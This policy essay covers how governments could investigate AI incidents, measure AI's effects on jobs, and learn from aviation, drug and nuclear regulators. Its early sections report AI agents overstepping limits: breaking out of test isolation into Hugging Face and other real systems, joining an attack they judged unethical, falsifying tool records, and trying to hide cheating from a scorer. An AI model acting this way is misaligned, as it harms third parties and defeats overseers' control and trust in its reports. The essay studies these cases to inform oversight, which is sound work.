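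With those, they can repeat the accident as often as they like, which air crash investigators cannot do. They could give the agent a copy of the original records 100 times with the manager's instruction, and another 100 times with one that plainly forbids deletion. If the agent deletes the records 60 times with the manager's wording and never with the clearer wording, the wording was probably the main cause. If it still deletes them 50 times with the clearer wording, they should suspect the model. Rare failures are harder to reproduce, since an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 runs will usually get through 300 without a mistake.

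If alignment were known to be easy, investigators could ask the agent what it did and believe the answer. This would save a lot of time, but the agent could report only what it knew. An agent that thought it was working on a test copy of a system would honestly say so, and the investigators would still have to find out who had connected it to the real system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined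 the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Several of the ordinary causes contributed. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The software around the agents had previously unknown security flaws. Agents also adopted goals from one another, and OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere.

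People also made mistakes that no amount of work on the model would correct. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. The managers who handled a related server failure in early July did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing.

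But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and that over 90% of those already active on the message board quickly joined in anyway. A few refused. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. An obedient agent given an impossible task would have reported that it was impossible and stopped, so the break-in counts against the premise that alignment is easy.

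It is less certain how far this counts against the premise that alignment is easy. OpenAI later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This suggests the testing setup mattered a great deal. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to show its products were safer than its experiments, so an outsider should repeat the comparison.

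The two reports also differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes the agents' attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the incident. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a correct answer they had got by cheating, and they were concerned that the scorer would check how they got it, although it did not. Hiding the solutions better would stop an agent that was looking for answers, but it would do little to stop one that already had the answer and was trying to disguise how it got it.

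### Misconfigured tests and a health portal

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. A model looking for its fictional target could therefore find a real company instead.

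An obedient model could easily have this accident, since it would believe what it had been told. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its three models behaved differently, though, once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself on poor evidence that it was not.
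- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on, in two of them after deciding that the company must be part of the exercise.

The research model's case fits a world where alignment is easy. Opus 4.7's case counts against that premise, at least in the two runs where the model had no such excuse. Mythos 5's case could be an honest mistake or a rationalisation, and AISI's later tests of the same model make rationalisation more likely. Anthropic was also judging its own product. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have all the transcripts and some access to the models.

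The Australian government learned on 10 September that its Medicare portal, part of the public health insurance system, had been accessed on 18 June. Those dates do not establish whether the cause was a wrong setting, a person with bad intentions or a disobedient agent, so the case is not evidence for or against easy alignment. The 84-day gap does show how long an investigator may have to wait. If a company deleted its logs after 60 days, the records of the access would have been gone for more than three weeks before the government knew it needed them.

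### What the NTSB does after a crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress separated it from the transport department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's rules. No more than three of its five members can belong to the same party.

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or certain near-disasters, such as a fire in flight. AI accidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. OpenAI needed about nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A duty to notify would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to monitor their agents.

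The airline must then preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders until the NTSB has finished with them. For an AI accident, the equivalent is the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, the logs of what it did, and any alerts that staff received. These are easier to lose than wreckage. Most of the agent records that METR examined had small gaps, often because a virtual computer had reset. In about 7% of the records, agents had deliberately falsified tool records, although the cases METR found were all small experiments. An obedient agent would not falsify its records, but computer resets would still leave gaps in them.

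Investigators also need to be able to use what the company preserves. OpenAI encrypted the research model and locked it away after the incident. This was sensible for security, but it meant that METR could not run the model. A permanent investigator could have a secure laboratory for running such models. Even then, it would struggle to recreate an event in which 1,200 agents influenced one another on the live internet.

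The NTSB gets much of its technical knowledge through the "party system". It invites the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others to supply experts who help establish the facts, and the Federal Aviation Administration always takes part. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party, and the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. The companies have an interest in blaming one another, but that also gives each a reason to check what the others say. In a similar inquiry into the July break-in, Hugging Face engineers could have questioned OpenAI's account during the investigation.

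After the analysis, the five members vote on the "probable cause" and any contributing factors. The NTSB has already done this for AI. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone. The agency also listed Uber's weak safety procedures and the state's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. A similar finding about Hugging Face might name the agents' tendency to exceed their task as the cause, and the impossible tasks, the missing monitors and the June decision not to stop the test as contributing factors.

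The NTSB publishes recommendations but cannot order changes. The transport department must reply within 90 days to those it receives. Publicity can still work quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, without a regulator telling it to, and found three incidents of its own a day later.

The NTSB's conclusions are inadmissible in civil lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the facts its investigators collect. This encourages people to speak frankly without depriving victims of evidence. If the government decides somebody probably caused a crash on purpose, the FBI takes the lead. An AI investigator would need a similar rule for deliberate misuse, since a criminal suspect has different rights from an engineer who made a mistake.

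### Investigation by invitation

METR and Redwood got far more access than outsiders usually do. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers, and examined about 1,300 agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI first offered two days and a much smaller selection of records. It twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

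OpenAI still set the terms. It limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It could redact any non-public information except the inquiry's general terms, though METR said the report disclosed any other important redactions.

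In July, METR had proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI it got only the records and the interviews. Without the model and the training data, it could not investigate how the agents had learned to behave as they did, which a developer most needs to know to correct misalignment.

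A private investigator also has to consider whether developers will invite it back. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A separate METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted lawmakers to consider requiring investigations of accidents above a set level of severity.

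To improve on METR's investigation, the American and British governments would need the power to demand the model and the training records, and investigators who did not depend on being asked back. They would not need better researchers than METR's. METR also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records it had. Because Sol agents had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the copies had misled it. Easy alignment would remove that worry, but AI assistants might still make errors like the one METR caught late, when an assistant overlooked a large amount of data.

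### What developers have to report

An investigator can't open a case that nobody has reported. Several governments have written reporting rules since 2024, with very different deadlines.

| Rule | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
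| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the US House | 7 days |

The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident. A company that discovers a breach after 80 days and reports it within the next three can still comply, so short deadlines do little to close gaps like the one in Australia.

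The definitions of a reportable incident matter at least as much. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures somebody. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, did not qualify. The federal bill, from the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, covers attempts to evade human oversight, stolen models and dangerous capabilities, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Neither the California law nor the bill would clearly cover an agent that followed its instructions but wiped a hospital's appointment system because of a wrong setting. If alignment is easy, most accidents will be like this,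 so a reporting rule should depend on how much harm occurred as well as on how the model behaved.

The reports also have to contain enough information for an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A draft of the EU's code asked developers to analyse the root causes of incidents, but the EU had not explained how when the paper appeared in August 2025.

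Congress could replace the state rules with a federal one. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft act would require large developers to report critical safety incidents and would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models.

### A permanent board?

The United States has tried a version of the National Transportation Safety Board for computer security. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board inside the Department of Homeland Security, with part-time members from government and technology companies. In 2024 the board found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating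 Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

Two bills would each create a successor to the last board. On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department that dismissed its predecessor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the new board could not regulate anyone or assign civil or criminal liability, and each investigation would need a majority vote of its members. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent five-member board with subpoena power and a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber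 Incident Probe*.

Markey's version would add more to what METR can already do, because its board could issue subpoenas and would not be part of an agency that might share the blame for an incident. Either board would be harder to abolish than the old one because Congress would have created it. But both bills mainly cover cyber incidents, so they might not cover an AI system that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose.

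The best objection to a permanent board is that it might have little to do. METR's May 2026 report listed 44 incidents at the major developers, but they included faked results as well as escapes from test environments, and not every faked result needs a national inquiry. Suppose a board has 12 staff who cost $250,000 each, or $3 million a year. That is $500,000 a case if there are six serious cases a year, and $3 million if there is only one. Even then, if a repeat of a typical serious accident would do $10 million of damage, the board would pay for itself by preventing one repeat every three years.

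A temporary inquiry costs nothing in years without accidents, and the government can choose members who know the system that failed. But it has to find staff and negotiate access while evidence disappears, and the ministers who appoint it may have bought the system. METR and OpenAI agreed terms only nine days after OpenAI recognised its role in the break-in, partly because they left out the hardest questions.

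A small permanent team with legal powers and a list of specialists to call on would avoid most of these problems. Congress could place it in the NTSB, which already investigates crashes involving automated driving and is independent of the departments that buy AI. In quiet periods the team could study near misses and practise rerunning failed agents. It should choose cases partly by the harm they cause. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorts incidents on scales of how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it concealed, so an obedient agent that destroyed every record in a hospital by mistake would score zero on both.

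AISI and its American counterpart could lend the team engineers and computers, but they should not lead its inquiries. Either institute may have tested the model before release and missed the fault, and both rely on the company under investigation to volunteer access to its next model. AISI planned to have METR review AISI's own incident in July, and a permanent investigator could review such incidents without AISI's permission.

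## What can a state learn about AI's effects on work and society?

AI can change a country without causing any incident to investigate. If 1,000 firms each hire eight graduates instead of ten because a model now does part of the work, 2,000 graduates miss out on a job and no firm has anything to report. Easy alignment would not prevent this and might speed it up, since employers would hand more work to models they could trust. A government deciding whether to pay for retraining has to learn about such changes from statistics.

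States can collect some of these statistics better than anyone else. American law requires households to answer the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year. Employers report wages to state governments for unemployment insurance, and tax returns show the income of freelancers, whom payroll records miss. Freelancers may feel the effects of AI early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

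But no government record shows what people ask a model to do. Only AI companies have that information, in their usage logs.

### One survey, two questions

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts. It then began asking about use in "any business function", as the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. The figures from just before and after the change come from the think tank EIG, the May 2026 figure from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, and the July figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

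| Date | Question asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | About 22% |

Reported AI use among American firms rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 73%, in the two months when the question's wording changed. Use grew by only about 0.3 points a month on the old question and 0.6 points a month on the new one. Even at the faster rate, two months of real growth would explain about 1.2 of the 7.3 points, so the new wording must explain most of the rest. If the whole rise were real and continued at that pace, every American firm would be using AI by the end of 2027. Comparing answers across the two questions also makes AI use appear to have more than doubled between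 September 2025 and July 2026. On the new question alone, it rose by a little over a quarter in eight months.

Statisticians know how to avoid this problem without help from AI experts. For a few weeks, a statistics office can ask a random half of its sample the old questions and the other half the new ones. The difference between their answers measures the effect of the wording.

AI experts could have helped more with the Census Bureau's original question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company would not have known how to answer it. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, but firms that use Ramp may be unusually keen on new technology. The new question could still miss some use. A bookkeeper may not know that their accounting software now includes a language model, and will answer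 "no" unless the survey names such features.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The 32% includes every employee of those firms, whether or not they used AI themselves, so a bank with 10,000 staff counts in full even if only one department uses it.

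Firms' forecasts of their AI use have been fairly good so far. In the same period, they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, which was about right. Their expectations for the first half of 2025 were also accurate, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A labour ministry could therefore get some months' notice of changes in AI use from a survey it already has.

### Is AI costing young people jobs?

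Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do an occupation's tasks. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). Firms mostly slowed hiring rather than dismissing people, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

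Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points, but it halved once they adjusted for how many graduates work in each occupation. Something else could have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI could be best at what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

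*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and found no spike in unemployment. Among graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not in further study, unemployment was 7.3%, within the range from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but still showed no significant increase.

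Both results can be right. If ten people who would have become programmers take jobs in shops instead, employment in exposed occupations falls by ten and unemployment stays the same. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) found signs of this when it ranked college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually take. It reports that employment among new graduates of the most exposed majors initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

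Household surveys can also miss modest changes. If a survey included 2,000 recent graduates, an unemployment rate of 7.3% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so a real rise of one point could easily go unnoticed.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. Managers may find it harder to train and supervise juniors they rarely meet, so they hire experienced people instead. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations on either measure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect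 of AI mostly disappeared. The timing also fits remote work, since Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for remote work reduced their 18-point difference only to about 15 points. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after most offices had settled their rules on remote work. Remote work probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

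The state can check the 19% figure against its own data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in ADP's records but only about two points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagreed most on education, health and public administration. A minister who applied the 19% figure to the whole economy would probably exaggerate the problem.

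*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that match workers to employers. It reports that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to changes in interest rates. The records cover far more employers than ADP's, but Tucker had to measure exposure by industry, which puts a bank's cleaners in the same group as its analysts.

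### What data would settle it?

More data of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and the ability to work from home. Researchers need to know which firms adopted AI, when, and for which tasks. They also need each firm's rules on remote work and the age, occupation, pay and starting date of its employees. If junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI but kept everybody in the office, remote work could not be the reason.

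Researchers cannot answer this with ADP's data, because the company removes the firms' identities before they see the records. A statistics office can link records under legal protection. Lambert and Schindler report that researchers in Denmark have matched surveys of AI use to administrative records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls for detailed data on how workplaces adopt AI so that researchers can separate the effects of remote work and AI.

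Even linked records would leave some doubt about AI's effects, because firms choose whether to adopt it. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which entry-level employment at the biggest spenders on AI grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. AI may have helped these firms grow, or growing firms may have had more money to spend on it. A government could avoid this problem in its own offices by drawing lots to decide which job centres get a new AI tool first, although the results might not apply to other workplaces, such as law firms.

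Whether the main cause is remote work or AI affects what a government should do. If it is remote work, employers can fix much of the problem by training and mentoring juniors better, but better mentoring will not bring back tasks that juniors have lost to AI.

### What company data can add

Anthropic's Economic Index is the best-known measure based on usage logs. It sorts conversations with the company's model, Claude, by work task and estimates whether Claude is doing the task for the user or helping the user do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the index with the payroll data and found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, which no household survey could have shown.

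But the index covers only one company's customers, and Claude itself does the sorting. If an insurer moved 1,000 employees from Claude to ChatGPT, the index would show less AI use in insurance even though nobody had stopped using AI. Anthropic also decides what to publish and when to change the categories. The index's first release covered only the consumer version of Claude, while later ones included businesses that use Claude through their own software.

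A government could ask every large AI company for the same monthly counts of conversations by task and region, excluding users' text and any group small enough to identify someone. The counts would also help a competition authority see whether one firm was becoming dominant. AI specialists would help negotiate the terms because they would know to ask how often the companies misclassify conversations, and whether an agent that works for eight hours counts as one conversation or hundreds.

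Specialists could also update the estimates of which tasks models can do. The main exposure measure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* relies on ratings made with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, compared with more than 40% by mid-2025. New ratings might not change the findings about past effects much, because the paper found similar results with five other measures. They would be more useful for predicting which jobs AI will affect next.

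### Persuasion and emotional reliance

AISI studies some social effects itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An obedient model would do this for any campaign that instructed it to, so easy alignment offers little protection against such persuasion.

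In earlier experiments, AISI studied what makes models persuasive by measuring people's political opinions before and after they talked to one. Larger models changed opinions more, but extra training in persuasion made a bigger difference than size, and a small open model with such training could rival a much larger one. A regulator that watched only the largest models would therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

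A chatbot that persuades people in an experiment won't necessarily change an election. In AISI's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But when AISI randomly assigned people to research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search, both groups' knowledge improved by almost the same amount. AISI cautions that some other studies have found otherwise, and that it is still unclear how much AI systems increase belief in misinformation.

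AISI also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain about emotional reliance on AI. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If the daily figure holds for all British adults, about two million people use AI this way every day. AISI also found that posts on an online forum for users of AI companions rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate during a service outage, and many users described anxiety, low mood or trouble sleeping.

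People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached users, so the forum cannot show how common such distress is. It also cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people seek them out. A health ministry could learn more by adding a few questions to a survey that follows the same people for years and, with their consent, linking the answers to medical records.

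### Should an AI institute do this work?

Studying AI's effects on employment is mostly a job for statistics offices and labour ministries. The Census Bureau rewrote its own question, and its economists used exposure ratings that anyone can download to produce some of the best evidence on young workers. AISI itself focuses on effects closely tied to what models can do and leaves broader economic effects aside.

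In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor, which would work with the statistics agencies. In January 2026 the British government announced a cross-government unit on AI and the future of work. Neither plan made an AI institute responsible for employment statistics.

The objection is weaker for persuasion, because researchers have to train and compare models as well as survey people. But universities can do such work too, and Oxford researchers worked on the June study. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government will use AISI's findings to inform policy, but it does not name a decision that the work on persuasion or companionship has changed.

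A statistics office might need only three or four AI specialists to review survey questions, update task ratings and negotiate with companies. It could borrow them from an institute but should keep control of the surveys and publish the results on dates fixed in advance. An institute that relies on AI companies for early access to their models would have a reason not to press them for usage data.

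## What do regulators of older technologies show?

Regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and cars also depend on companies for much of what they know. Governments employ aeronautical engineers and pharmacologists because a product that works exactly as designed can still kill people if the design is wrong, and its maker may not notice or may keep quiet. They need these experts even though none of the products has goals of its own that could be misaligned. An obedient AI system could also have a dangerous design flaw that its developer misses or hides.

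### Two crashes of a compliant aircraft

An American airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its designers had written it to, and the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

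The FAA at first kept most of the certification work for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, but only 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 designees.

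During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful without updating all the documents it had given the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and very few specialists in how people interact with machines. It concluded that staff shortages may have left too few specialists involved. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further, arguing that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but a Senate Commerce Committee inquiry under a Republican chairman was also critical, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots'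 reactions when the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

The FAA lacked people who understood the aircraft well enough to know what to ask. More engineers alone would not have been enough, because the agency also lacked a direct line to the people who could have answered. Several designees knew important facts and did not tell the FAA, and Boeing's managers stood between the designees and the FAA's specialists. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Delegation is normal around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider it unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved.

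Congress tried to fix both problems in 2020. The FAA now approves each designee itself and appoints safety advisers to work with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The law also forbids undue pressure on designees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. An expert panel required by the law made 53 recommendations in 2024, 44 of them to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

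Even after the 2020 law, part of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX blew off in flight in January 2024 because Boeing had assembled the aircraft incorrectly. The FAA then limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build each month, and raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*).

The FAA has since run something close to an experiment on delegation. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's alternated weeks certifying that newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft were safe to fly. The FAA (2026) reports that the two groups had comparable findings after eight months, and in July 2026 it gave the whole job back to Boeing. This suggests that government inspectors add little to a routine final check. However, Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and it could not reveal faults that both groups missed. It also tested only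 whether finished aircraft matched their approved design. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* points out that approving the design is a separate step, and that the FAA had failed at that step with MCAS.

### Thalidomide and the price of delay

In 1960 an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. That September an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, went to Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer trained in both medicine and pharmacology. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and asked for more. Each time the company resubmitted, she found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After reading a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, she also asked whether it was safe in pregnancy.

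In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where samples had been handed out for trials.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, first refused the application to sell thalidomide before she knew that it caused birth defects. She could recognise weak evidence, and she had the authority to act on it. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object before a deadline. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a company had to prove that its drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval. The proposed American AI Security Act resembles the older rule, because a developer could release its model if the government ran out of time.

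Delay can also kill people. Suppose 100 new drugs await review. Two of them would each kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed, and the reviewers would catch both. The other 98 would each save 100 lives a year, so each month of review leads to about 817 deaths (98 × 100 / 12). A seven-month review would lead to about 5,700 deaths, slightly fewer than the 6,000 it prevents, but a two-year review would lead to 19,600, more than three times as many as it prevents.

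The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without making them noticeably better. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries. By the 1980s, though, even the FDA's defenders agreed that its reviews took too long.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and accepted deadlines in return. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's General Accounting Office. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that no more than 56,000 years had been lost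 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

Much of the benefit of these extra experts therefore came from approving good drugs sooner. The same could be true of AI if alignment is easy, since most models would then be safe to release and a slow review would mainly delay useful ones.

The main criticism of the fees is that they bring the FDA too close to the industry. They now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its drug review programme. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't buy a favourable decision directly. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. The review deadlines may also cause harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later,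 although FDA staff disputed the data.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can go anywhere on the site and question anyone, and they normally move on within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Specialists at headquarters review reactor designs, and a committee of outside experts checks the most important reviews.

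Constant access does not guarantee that inspectors will find a fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the cooling water. NRC engineers had suspected cracks in plants of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. The agency had the expertise in this case, but its managers chose not to act on it.

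Critics also make the opposite complaint, that the NRC's caution helped stall the industry. No American utility ordered a new reactor for nearly three decades after 1978. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million work hours preparing its application for design approval. The NRC then took about three and a half years to review the design, finishing its technical review in 2020.

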